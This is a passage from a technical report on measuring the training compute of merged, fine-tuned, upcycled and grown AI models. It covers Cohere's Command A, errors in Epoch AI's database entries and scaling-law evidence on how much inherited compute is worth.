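If the multipliers add up to one, the base terms cancel and the result is the ordinary weighted average. The multipliers don't have to add up to one, and a negative multiplier moves the model away from what a sibling learned. That sibling's training still counts towards the merged model's compute, because it helped determine the final weights.

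Finally, a developer can join separately trained components, such as a vision encoder and a language model. New layers usually connect the two by turning the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process. The joined model contains both components in full, with no averaging.

### How Cohere built Command A

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a model with 111 billion parameters that went through two rounds of merging:

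1. Cohere pretrained the model and fine-tuned it to follow instructions.
2. It trained six copies of this model separately, to specialise in code, safety, mathematics, multilingual text, long documents and answering questions from retrieved documents.
3. It merged the six specialists into one model.
4. It trained six copies of the merged model, this time with reinforcement learning and related methods suited to each area.
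5. It merged those six.
6. It trained the result further to improve its style and repair flaws from the merging.

Both merges were weighted averages. Cohere tuned the weights by hand, for instance raising a specialist's weight if the merged model did badly in its area. It also tried task vectors and SLERP, which interpolates between models along an arc instead of a straight line, but neither improved the results significantly.

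The merging took almost no compute. A weighted average of six models needs six multiplications and five additions per parameter, or about 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP for a model this size. Training takes about 6.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so each merge used about as much compute as training on two tokens. Testing the candidates took much more compute, since Cohere tracked 500 metrics. The compute for those tests doesn't belong in the lineage total, for the same reason that compute for other experiments doesn't.

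### Counting each stretch of training once

To count the lineage compute of a merged model, list every distinct stretch of training that fed into it and add each one once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tunes four specialists from it with 5 × 10²² FLOP each, and averages them:

- Base model, once: 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Four specialists: 4 × (5 × 10²²) = 2 × 10²³ FLOP
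- Merged model: 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Each specialist has a lineage total of 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the four totals gives 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 3.5 times the correct figure because it counts the base model's training four times.

The error grows with every round of merging. Adding up the parents' totals for Command A would count its pretraining six times after the first merge and 36 times after the second. The correct total includes the pretraining, the instruction training, the twelve specialist runs and the final polishing once each. If Cohere's search had given a specialist a weight of zero, that specialist's training would be left out of the total.

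Averaging checkpoints from one run adds almost nothing to the count, because the latest checkpoint's training already includes that of the earlier ones. For example, averaging a 20-billion-parameter model's checkpoints at 9, 9.5 and 10 trillion tokens gives a lineage total of 10 trillion tokens, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the three checkpoints' training compute would give 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V2.5, released in September 2024, is a real merge with only partial overlap. Its parents were DeepSeek-V2's chat version and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the coding model that DeepSeek had branched off from V2 before its pretraining was finished. The calculation appears in *Compute-intensive models*, a public table whose columns match those of Epoch AI's database and which is probably an older copy of part of it. The history looks like this:

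random weights → (4.2 trillion tokens) → checkpoint → (4 trillion tokens) → V2 → V2 chat

checkpoint → (6 trillion tokens) → Coder-V2

V2 chat + Coder-V2 → V2.5

Counting their shared training once, the two parent models were trained on 14.2 trillion tokens. With 21 billion active parameters, that took 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding the fine-tuning of both parents. Adding the parents' totals of 8.2 and 10.2 trillion tokens would count the shared first 4.2 trillion twice and give 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

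The parents' totals alone aren't enough for this calculation. If DeepSeek hadn't disclosed where Coder-V2 branched off, the combined history could have been anywhere from 10.2 trillion tokens (if Coder-V2 continued from the finished V2) to 18.4 trillion (if the two shared no training).

### Merges without further training

DeepSeek apparently did no more training after merging V2.5's parent models. V2.5's added compute is therefore close to zero, but its lineage compute is about 40% higher than Coder-V2's.

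A merged model can have more lineage compute than any of its parents and still do worse than one of them on a given task, so V2.5 won't necessarily write better code than Coder-V2. Averaging two sets of weights can undo some of what each parent learned. Cohere found that giving one specialist more weight in the merge usually improved the model in that specialist's area but made it worse in others, in ways that were hard to predict. Even small formatting differences between the specialists' training data caused conflicts.

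Merging can also push a model over a legal threshold without any new training. Suppose two open models each have a lineage total of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, of which 6 × 10²⁴ is shared. Anyone with enough memory to load the weights can average them in a few minutes, and the merged model has a lineage total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That count is correct, but it would be hard to justify giving that person the same duties as a company that had trained such a model. The largest-constituent rule that Erben and colleagues suggest would leave the total at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which seems to better reflect the merged model's likely ability.

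### Unrelated ancestors

If the parents have no training in common, the merged model's total is the sum of their full totals. This rarely happens with averaging, because averaging unrelated models usually produces one that doesn't work. Their hidden units are in different orders and have to be matched up before the weights are averaged. Cohere started all its specialists from the same instruction-trained model, partly to preserve their ability to handle long texts.

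Unrelated ancestors are much more common when developers join components. For example, Nvidia's NVLM models combine Alibaba's language model Qwen2-72B with the vision encoder InternViT-6B. The lineage total includes the training compute of both, plus whatever Nvidia added. The Frontier Model Forum's rule for models that a developer combines and then trains further would give the same total.

Discovering that Composer 2 had a base model raised its total, but discovering that a merged model's parents share an ancestor lowers the merged model's total. Suppose the two parents have totals of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. If they are treated as unrelated, the merged model's total is 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a weight test then shows that they are related, and training records confirm that both started from the same model of 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that model is counted once and the total falls to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

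### How Epoch AI records inherited compute

Epoch AI's documentation defines a model's training compute as the total, including pretraining and "pretrained base models used as components". Fine-tuning compute also has its own column. Training counts as fine-tuning if the developers call it that, or if they clearly used a pretrained model in a distinct phase of training.

For a derived model, the training compute column should therefore contain lineage compute, and the fine-tuning column should contain added compute. Subtracting the second from the first gives inherited compute. For example, *Compute-intensive models* lists Meta's Code Llama-70B with 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute and 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP of fine-tuning compute, which leaves 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP inherited from Llama 2-70B. Adding the two columns would count the fine-tuning twice.

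Many entries are missing the information needed for this. In a mid-2026 copy of Epoch AI's field list, the database had 3,731 models:

| Field | Models with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Base model | 709 | 19% |
| Fine-tuning compute | 260 | 7% |

Even if all 260 models with fine-tuning compute also name a base model, another 449 name a base model but have no figure for the compute the later developer added. A user can estimate this figure by subtracting the base model's training compute from the derived model's, but this fails when the added compute is small. Google's Flan-PaLM is recorded at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its base, PaLM, at 2.5272 × 10²⁴, so the subtraction gives a negative number. The fine-tuning column gives 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP for Flan-PaLM.

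A blank base-model field doesn't show that a developer started from random weights, so the notes are still worth reading. The table names no base for Yi-1.5-34B, but the notes describe the model as the older Yi trained on another 500 billion tokens. Its compute figure covers both the original training and the additional training.

The definitions also leave unclear whether "components" means any base model or only parts such as vision encoders, although most of the entries below support the broader reading. DataHub's *API Access* lists the columns in a March 2026 copy of the database. The copy's file of frontier models has separate columns for training compute, base model compute and the total of "base + finetune". If training compute always included the base model, the total would be redundant. The file also has a column for post-training compute, but the short descriptions don't make clear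 how that differs from fine-tuning compute. These columns can't safely be added together without checking a few rows by hand.

According to Epoch AI, a fine-tuned model's training time leaves out the time spent training a previously published base model, even though its training compute includes the base model's compute. Dividing compute by time can therefore make the later developer's chips look faster than they were. If the base model accounts for 99% of the compute, they will look 100 times faster.

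### What the entries contain

The table below shows how *Compute-intensive models* treats eight derived models. The entries date from March 2025 or earlier, so Epoch AI may have corrected some of them since.

| Model | Base model listed | Training compute | Is inherited compute included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama-70B | Llama 2-70B | 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 5.17 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes |
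| EXAONE Deep 32B | EXAONE 3.5 32B | 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes |
| Minerva 540B | PaLM 540B | 2.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes |
| NVLM-X 72B | Qwen2-72B and InternViT-6B | 3.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Language model only |
| Gemma 3 27B | SigLIP 400M | 2.27 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No, but the encoder is small |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | None | 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Apparently not |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | None | 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP | Apparently not |

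An entry that includes inherited compute also includes any error in the base model's estimate. R1's figure uses 4.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, an estimate based on chip-hours and the H800's peak speed in an 8-bit number format. The compute formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. Revising V3's entry to the lower figure would require lowering R1's to about 3.9 × 10²⁴, along with the entry of every other model built on V3.

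The NVLM entries treat added training inconsistently. NVLM-X's total includes 2.0 × 10²² FLOP of Nvidia's training on top of Qwen2-72B's. NVLM-H had 5.4 × 10²² FLOP of further training, but its total is just the Qwen figure, because the notes call the extra compute negligible. The model with more training therefore has the lower total. The differences are under 2%, so they hardly matter for a chart, but anyone who subtracted the Qwen figure to find the added compute would get zero for NVLM-H.

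None of the NVLM totals includes the vision encoder. According to the notes to one of them, training the encoder probably took negligible compute. The notes include a comparison with an encoder of about 4 billion parameters, which took 1.07 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is under 4% of the language model's compute but five times what Nvidia added to NVLM-X. The only base listed in Gemma 3's entry is a vision encoder with 400 million parameters, so filtering out every model with a base would exclude Gemma 3, which Google DeepMind trained on 14 trillion tokens.

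The largest errors in these entries are for Alibaba's models. The figure for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B covers only the 5.5 trillion tokens of its continued pretraining. If Alibaba started from Qwen2.5-32B, which is listed in the table at 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the lineage total is about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the recorded figure. If Qwen2-VL-72B's language component started as Qwen2-72B, which seems likely from its name and size, its lineage total is about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the recorded figure.

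The reasoning model QwQ-32B, for example, is listed with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B as its base but with the same compute as Qwen2.5-32B, 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the listed base is right, the compute figure is too low. If Alibaba actually built QwQ from Qwen2.5-32B, the base is wrong and the compute figure is about right, apart from the reinforcement learning.

### Adding up a family of models

Adding up lineage totals gives the wrong figure for how much compute developers used. Three entries from *Compute-intensive models* show how large the error can be. Meta trained Llama 3.1-70B. Nvidia and AI Singapore, a national research programme, each built a model on it.

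| Model | Developer | Added compute | Lineage compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | Meta | 7.93 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.93 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | Nvidia | 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 7.93 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| SEA-LION V3 70B | AI Singapore | 8.1 × 10²² FLOP | 8.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Sum | | 8.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.39 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The three developers together used about 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for these models. The sum of the lineage totals is three times as high, because it includes Meta's pretraining three times. For a base model with a hundred lightly fine-tuned descendants, the sum would be about a hundred times the compute actually used.

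The error is even worse in comparisons between developers or countries. AI Singapore's own training was about 1% of its model's lineage compute, so a chart of lineage totals by country would show Singapore with roughly 100 times the compute its developers used. Heavier further training makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. The recorded totals for Google's PaLM, Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM add up to 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but PaLM's pretraining and the three rounds of further training took only about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

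To sum the compute correctly, a user should group the rows by base model, count each base once, and add only the later developers' own compute. This will still miss some overlaps. The entry for Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in December 2024, names no base model, but its notes use the same 15 trillion tokens and 7 million H100-hours as those for Llama 3.1-70B. The two may well share a pretraining run, in which case the sum should include it only once. A search for duplicate totals wouldn't find this overlap, because the recorded totals are 6.9 and 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They differ mainly because they were calculated with different utilisation rates.

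### Growth trends

A chart of the largest models over time doesn't add up the rows, so it avoids this kind of double counting. Inherited compute can still affect the trend if new models are built on old ones. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a developer releases a model every year, always continuing from the last one, and uses five times as much new compute each time:

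| Year | Added compute | Lineage compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 25 | 31 |
| 4 | 125 | 156 |

Lineage compute grows sixfold in the first year and then about fivefold a year, which is the growth rate of added compute. If added compute grows by a factor of g each year, the ratio of lineage compute to added compute approaches g / (g − 1). For g = 5 that is 1.25, so using lineage compute instead of added compute raises the trend line by at most 25% and hardly changes its slope.

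The choice matters much more when growth is slow. At 1.5-fold growth, lineage compute approaches three times added compute. If the developer uses the same amount of compute every year, lineage compute goes 1, 2, 3, 4, which looks like rapid growth at first. Lineage totals will also jump, without a matching jump in added compute, if developers who used to start from random weights begin to build on their old models.

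In Epoch AI's field list, a frontier model is one that ranked in the top 5 by training compute when it came out, but on its page introducing the database, the cutoff is the top 10. Under either definition, a few small refreshes of the largest model could take most of the places, since each would have slightly more lineage compute than the last. This is another reason to leave refreshes out of a trend.

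xAI's Grok models, the largest in these sources, may be a case of this. The table puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI puts Grok 4, its largest known training run as of mid-2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶. If Grok 4 reused Grok-3's pretraining, the two figures overlap heavily, and adding them would greatly overstate what xAI used. The figures themselves can't show whether it did, because, as Epoch AI notes, the Grok 4 estimate relies mostly on vague public statements from the company.

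### Counts above a threshold

Inherited compute has a much larger effect on the number of models above a threshold. Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so by lineage compute every fine-tuned version of it is above 10²⁵ FLOP, however little compute the fine-tuning used. The count then depends mostly on how many people fine-tune large open models and how many of the resulting models a database includes.

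Epoch AI limits this in its projections by counting only notable models "involving a new training run". It projects about 30 such models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. This criterion would exclude the student's model, but it isn't clear how it applies to a large continuation of an older model. By the earlier estimates, Composer 2 has a lineage total of at least 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Cursor's own share could be as low as 9 × 10²⁴. Whether Composer 2 belongs in a count of models above 10²⁵ FLOP depends on whether the new run has to pass the threshold alone.

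The same question arises for Inflection-2.5, which Inflection AI released in March 2024. The company stated that training the model took 40% of the compute used for GPT-4, which would be about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the GPT-4 estimate in *Compute-intensive models*. But Inflection AI had reported about 10²⁵ FLOP for its previous model, Inflection-2. If Inflection-2.5 continued from the finished Inflection-2, its lineage total is at least that high, but if the company trained it from random weights, it is probably below the threshold. The table records it at 1.0001 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the estimate "Speculative", which means it could be wrong by a factor of about 30.

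Sometimes knowing the base model would be enough to show that a model exceeds a compute threshold. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives no figure for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, because the extra compute o1 uses when answering makes its benchmark scores a poor guide to its training compute. The list includes an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o. If OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that estimate is roughly right, o1's lineage compute is above the threshold however little training OpenAI added.

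## Estimating what inherited compute is worth

Lineage compute counts every FLOP equally, whether it was used to train the base model or in later training. This works for recording how much training produced a set of weights. It works as a measure of ability only if a FLOP used on the base model improves the final model as much as one used later. Researchers have tested this on models small enough to train hundreds of times. In some cases the earlier FLOP contributed as much as later ones, and in others training from scratch would have produced a better model.

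### Defining the from-scratch equivalent

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Suppose a developer trains a base model on D₁ tokens, then continues or enlarges it and trains on D₂ more. The from-scratch equivalent is the number of tokens, D_eq, that a model with the same final architecture would need to reach the same loss from random weights:

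L_scratch(D_eq) = L_reused(D₁, D₂)

Multiplying D_eq by six times the active parameters converts it to FLOP. The value of the inherited compute, as a share of its full amount, is then:

value = (from-scratch equivalent − added compute) / inherited compute

For example, if a model has 4 units of inherited compute and 1 unit of added compute, and training an equally good model from scratch would take 3 units, the inherited compute is worth (3 − 1) / 4, or 50%. A value of 0% means the base model contributed nothing. A negative value means it made the result worse, because the same added compute would have produced a better model starting from random weights.

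The value should be 100% when the developer keeps training the same model on the same kind of data. The two stages are then one run, and Liew and Kato expect the loss to depend only on D₁ + D₂. In continued pretraining experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues came close to 100% even with new data, since their models matched ones trained from scratch on the old and new data combined.

The value of inherited compute also depends on the data used to measure the loss. If a developer continues training a general model on computer code, the inherited compute may contribute little to predicting code but account for nearly all of the model's ability to answer history questions. Hernandez and colleagues studied this kind of transfer in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). According to Liew and Kato, Hernandez and colleagues found that training on ordinary language could make a model less able to learn code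 later, an effect they called ossification.

### A scaling law for upcycling

The most detailed measurements for upcycling come from Liew, Kato and Takase, in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and turned them into mixture-of-experts models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters in total. To see how the two stages of training interact, they trained a 0.1-billion-parameter dense model for five different lengths, upcycled each result, and trained each upcycled model for five different lengths. They did this for four designs, and the losses followed this formula:

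L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + E

- E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- D₁^(−α₁) is the head start from the base model. More training before the conversion means a lower loss afterwards.
- D₂^(−α₂) is the benefit of training after the conversion.
- α₃ ln D₁ is the interaction between the two stages. It shrinks the exponent on D₂, so the longer the base model trained, the more slowly the upcycled model improves.

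The interaction is small, but the fit is usually worse without it. In models with two active experts, dropping the term raised the typical error from 0.003 to almost 0.010 when there were eight experts in total, and made hardly any difference when there were four. Liew, Kato and Takase suggest that experts copied from a heavily trained layer are already close to a good solution, which makes it harder for them to specialise. They don't have a theory that predicts the term.

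To cover models of different sizes, they added a term for the number of dense parameters, and they fitted a separate formula to mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch. For a dense model with 1 billion parameters and the eight-expert design, their published constants give:

From scratch: L = 32.0 × D^(−0.161) + 1.343 + 0.165

Upcycled: L = 16.3 × D₁^(−0.043) × D₂^(−0.085 + 0.000798 ln D₁) + 0.837 + 0.165

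### Two base models compared

Suppose one developer starts from a dense model trained on 10 billion tokens and another from the same model trained on 50 billion. Both upcycle their models and train on 10 billion more tokens. For the second developer, the first term of the upcycled formula is 1.255, so the loss is 2.258. A model trained from scratch reaches that loss at 13.4 billion tokens, where 32.0 × D^(−0.161) equals 2.258 − 1.508, or about 0.75.

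The upcycled models use 1.75 billion parameters per token, so the comparison in FLOP looks like this:

| | Base trained on 10 billion tokens | Base trained on 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.308 | 2.258 |
| From-scratch equivalent in tokens | 8.9 billion | 13.4 billion |
| Inherited compute | 6.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Added compute | 1.05 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.05 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Lineage compute | 1.65 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4.05 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
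| From-scratch equivalent in FLOP | 9.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Value of inherited compute | −19% | 12% |

The shorter-trained base seems to be a slight handicap, but this result is within the margin of error. The upcycling formula's typical error on held-out results was 0.015, which corresponds to about 12% in the number of tokens, and rounding in the published constants adds a similar uncertainty. The first from-scratch equivalent could easily be 10 billion tokens, which would make the base worth nothing. The second result is clearer. The extra 40 billion tokens helped, but the inherited compute was worth far less than its full amount, since the second model's lineage compute is nearly three times its from-scratch equivalent.

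The value falls further if the developer trains for longer after upcycling. With the base trained on 50 billion tokens, the formulas give these results:

| Tokens after upcycling | From-scratch equivalent | Value of inherited compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 13.4 billion tokens | 12% |
| About 26 billion | About 26 billion tokens | 0% |
| 50 billion | 42 billion tokens | −29% |

The model trained from scratch catches up because its loss falls faster. Going from 10 to 20 billion tokens lowers its loss by 0.083, compared with about 0.056 for the upcycled model. Most of that difference comes from the two formulas' basic exponents, so the model trained from scratch also overtakes one upcycled from a lightly trained base, and does so sooner.

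Liew, Kato and Takase summarise the crossover with a threshold that depends on the size of the dense model, N₁:

D* ≈ 4 × (N₁ / 10⁹)^(−0.7 + 0.04 ln(N₁ / 10⁹)) billion tokens

For a dense model with 1 billion parameters, the threshold D* is 4 billion tokens. Its definition assumes that both stages have the same length, which makes it easy to misapply. At the threshold, training on D* tokens before upcycling and D* tokens after it gives the same loss as training on D* tokens from scratch, so the first stage adds nothing. If the base model trained for longer, the crossover comes later. In the example, it comes at 26 billion tokens.

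They also considered developers who have no base model yet and must supply the compute for both stages. For a fixed total compute budget, their formulas always predicted better results from training one model from scratch than from training a dense model and then upcycling it. This means a FLOP used on the dense stage improved the final model less than a FLOP used to train the final design directly.

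### Continued pretraining and growth

Liew and Kato later tested whether the same pattern holds when the model stays dense. They ran more than 450 training runs on models of up to 1 billion parameters. Some runs continued training general models on code or mathematics. Others doubled or quadrupled a model's size by stacking copies of its layers, or doubled its size by widening the layers.

The upcycling formula fitted these cases too. Liew and Kato compared it with several alternatives on eight ways of reusing a 0.1-billion-parameter model:

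| Formula | Typical error in the loss |
|---|---|
| With the interaction term | 0.001–0.003 |
| Without the interaction term | 0.002–0.009 |
| Separate terms for D₁ and D₂, added together | 0.004–0.011 |

They also tried a formula in which the loss depends only on D₁ + D₂. For continued pretraining, this amounts to assuming that lineage compute determines the loss, because the model's size doesn't change. The formula's typical error was 0.021 for code and 0.024 for mathematics, more than ten times that of the best formula. A token of general text and a token of code were not interchangeable, at least for predicting code or mathematics.

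We can estimate what extra inherited compute was worth for a grown model directly from the measured losses. In one set of runs, Liew and Kato stacked a model with about 0.5 billion parameters to make one with about 1 billion, then trained it on 258 billion tokens. The final loss was 2.1659 when the base model had been trained on 9 billion tokens and 2.1616 when it had been trained on 74 billion.

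The longer first stage took an extra 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the rate the loss was falling, the model with the weaker base would have needed about 19 billion more tokens to catch up, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Each extra FLOP in the base model was therefore worth about 60% of a FLOP used after growth. Given the random variation between runs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%, but it probably isn't zero.

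When the second stage was short, growing a model beat training one from scratch for every base that Liew and Kato tried. With more tokens, the model trained from scratch eventually overtook the grown one. They estimate that for stacking a 100-billion-parameter model, the crossover would come at 13 trillion tokens in each stage. The upcycling formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens for a dense model of the same size. The methods differ, but a gap of more than 30,000 times is a good reason not to rely on either figure at a scale 100 times larger than the experiments.

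The formula for continued pretraining and growth has limits even for small models. With a large enough D₁, the interaction term would cancel the whole benefit of further training. Liew and Kato put that point at around 10¹⁷ tokens in one case, but expect the formula to fail long before then. The formula also predicts that, with enough further training, a model grown from a lightly trained base will beat one from a heavily trained base. They tested this by training a tiny grown model on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the differences were too small to distinguish from random variation. In the larger runs above, the model grown from the heavily trained base was still ahead at the end, though its lead had shrunk from 0.008 to 0.004.

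### Larger comparisons give mixed results

*OLMoE* (2024) tested upcycling with a much more heavily trained base, a 1-billion-parameter dense model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The researchers upcycled it into a model with eight experts, two of them active, and trained it on 610 billion more tokens. They also trained the same design from scratch, and that model caught up with the upcycled one after about 500 billion tokens.

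At that point the 2 trillion inherited tokens gave the upcycled model no advantage over the one trained from scratch. If the upcycled model used 1.75 times as much compute per token as the dense one, its lineage compute was about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. The equally good model trained from scratch used 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so lineage compute overstated the upcycled model's training by a factor of about three.

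The crossover came when the new training reached 25% of the dense model's token count, much earlier than the 120% that Komatsuzaki and colleagues found. Papers interpret the 120% result differently. *OLMoE* treats it as the point where the two models are level after equal amounts of new training, so the inherited compute is worth 0%. Liew, Kato and Takase take it to mean that 2 trillion dense tokens plus 0.4 trillion upcycled tokens match 2.4 trillion from scratch, which would mean the inherited tokens kept their full value. The first reading fits the original experiment better, because that experiment compared the models by the training each did after the upcycled one was converted.

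Some of the difference between the two crossovers may come from details of the models. According to Tao and colleagues, the dense model used for *OLMoE* lacked a normalisation step and was initialised in a way that made later training less stable. They still decided against upcycling for their own training runs, which are far longer than the 500 billion tokens over which the upcycled model led. They think upcycling can make sense when a suitable dense model already exists and the further training is short. *Skywork-MoE* (2024) gives similar advice, and separates the case where the dense model has already been trained from the case where the developer must supply the compute for both stages.

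Jiang and colleagues report that upcycling made their Marco-MoE models learn much faster. The training after upcycling used 5.1 trillion tokens, 14% as many as the base model was trained on. That is before the *OLMoE* crossover if we count new tokens as a share of old ones, but long after it if we count only new tokens.

Growing a model that is already a mixture of experts seems to work better. Wang and colleagues grew a model with 3 billion parameters into one with 6 billion, starting from each of twelve checkpoints, and gave every version 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP of further training. Average benchmark accuracy was 38.8% for a model trained from scratch and 42.1% for one grown from the earliest checkpoint. It rose to 47.0% when the starting checkpoint had five times as much training as the earliest, and to 49.0% when it had eleven times as much. More inherited compute almost always helped, but with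 diminishing returns.

Wang and colleagues then held total compute fixed, which is the fairest test of lineage compute. Most of the grown models did about as well as the one trained from scratch, or slightly better, so inherited compute was worth roughly its full amount. Models grown from late checkpoints did worse, with little of the budget left to train them after growth. They advise spending at least about as much compute after growth as before it.

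This conflicts with the upcycling result that two stages were always worse for the same total compute. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues started from a model with a trained router and experts that already differed, whereas upcycling has to create both. They also measured accuracy instead of loss, and small differences in accuracy can be noise.

The model grown from 17 billion to 70 billion parameters scored 3 points higher than the original 17-billion-parameter model trained for longer, at equal total compute. This doesn't show what the inherited compute was worth, because the comparison didn't include a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch.

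### When a base model has trained for too long

More pretraining can improve a base model but make it worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints always did better. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one from 2.3 trillion. Overall, it performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so by this measure the second half of its pretraining compute added nothing.

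To find out why, they trained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, especially at high learning rates. Longer pretraining improved the models but also made them more fragile, and eventually the added fragility outweighed the improvement.

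Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that learning rate decay late in pretraining causes much of this fragility. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, two models trained for a long stage at a constant learning rate, sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the decay began and then rose sharply. In SmolLM3-3B, fine-tuning also began to erase more of the model's earlier abilities at exactly that point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove the cause.

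The decay probably isn't the whole explanation. In their small-model experiments, Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero at the end of every run, and the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile. Liew and Kato also found they needed the interaction term when they started from checkpoints saved before the decay.

Still, two base models with nearly the same training compute could be worth different amounts to a later developer if only one has been through its learning-rate decay. Wang and colleagues also found that extra pretraining helped less once the base model's decay had begun, and they prefer to grow a model from an earlier checkpoint. Developers can also limit how much of its original abilities a model loses in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues found that at the same fine-tuning loss, models trained with a lower learning rate kept more of those abilities.

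Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in OLMo-7B, which had also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be less vulnerable, or the 7B model may not have trained for long enough. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and the 7B model had reached only about 430. If the decline depends on that ratio, most frontier models are well below the level where it begins. Kimi K2 trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter and Llama 3.1 405B on fewer than 40. Very small models can be far above that level. Qwen3-0.6B, the base for Marco-MoE, trained on about 60,000 tokens per parameter. However, nobody has shown that the ratio predicts the decline, and Jiang and colleagues got good results from Qwen3-0.6B.

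### Using lineage compute as a guide to ability

Unless the base model is a handicap, the from-scratch equivalent should be at least as large as the added compute. Lineage compute can then exceed it by at most a factor of lineage compute divided by added compute. This gives a quick way to see how much the value of inherited compute matters for a particular model:

| Model | Inherited share of lineage compute | Largest possible overstatement |
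|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 1.2 times |
| Composer 2 | About 25% | 1.3 times |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 44% | 1.8 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 50% | 2 times |
| Marco-Mini | 83% | 6 times |

For Composer 2.5, it hardly matters whether Moonshot AI's training was worth its full amount or nothing. The value of inherited compute matters much more for Marco-Mini, because most of its lineage compute is inherited through upcycling, the method with the weakest evidence that inherited compute is worth its full amount.

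Lineage compute is a good guide for lightly modified models because they keep most of their parent's abilities, as Llama-Nemotron Ultra's test scores show. The limit is not informative for these models. Ultra's added compute was only 1–2% of what it inherited, so in theory lineage compute could overstate its training by a factor of 50 or more. The largest errors are likely when a developer both inherits a lot of compute and substantially changes the model or its purpose.

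Lineage compute can also underestimate a model's ability. In some of Wang and colleagues' runs, growing a model worked slightly better than training from scratch with the same total compute. Better data and post-training can have a much larger effect. The scaling laws above also don't cover reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap for models like Composer 2.5, where reinforcement learning may account for much of the added compute.

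The studies also used much less compute than Kimi K2.5, which is another reason for caution. Liew and Kato's largest grown model used about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP after growth, and Wang and colleagues' largest had a lineage total of 1.75 × 10²² FLOP. Kimi K2.5's total is more than 300 times the larger figure. The general pattern is that inherited compute is worth less when the developer changes the model and then trains it for a long time. This pattern appears across several methods and is likely to hold at larger scales, but the fitted constants are much less reliable.

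The *OLMoE* experiment shows how quickly the estimates lose precision as training tokens increase. It also used eight experts with two active, and its dense model was about the size of the one in the worked example, but it trained on far more tokens. The upcycling constants predict that a model trained from scratch would need about 750 billion tokens to match the upcycled one at 500 billion. In the experiment, it needed about 500 billion. Rounding in the published constants could explain the whole gap, so the formulas can't be used to tell whether the inherited compute was still worth anything at that point.

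For a frontier model, reporting lineage compute with the inherited share is therefore better than publishing a from-scratch equivalent based on these formulas. A developer who needs a real estimate could train a few smaller models both from scratch and from earlier models, with the same data and the same ratio of old to new training, and measure where the losses match.

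## Applying the European Union's rules to a modified model

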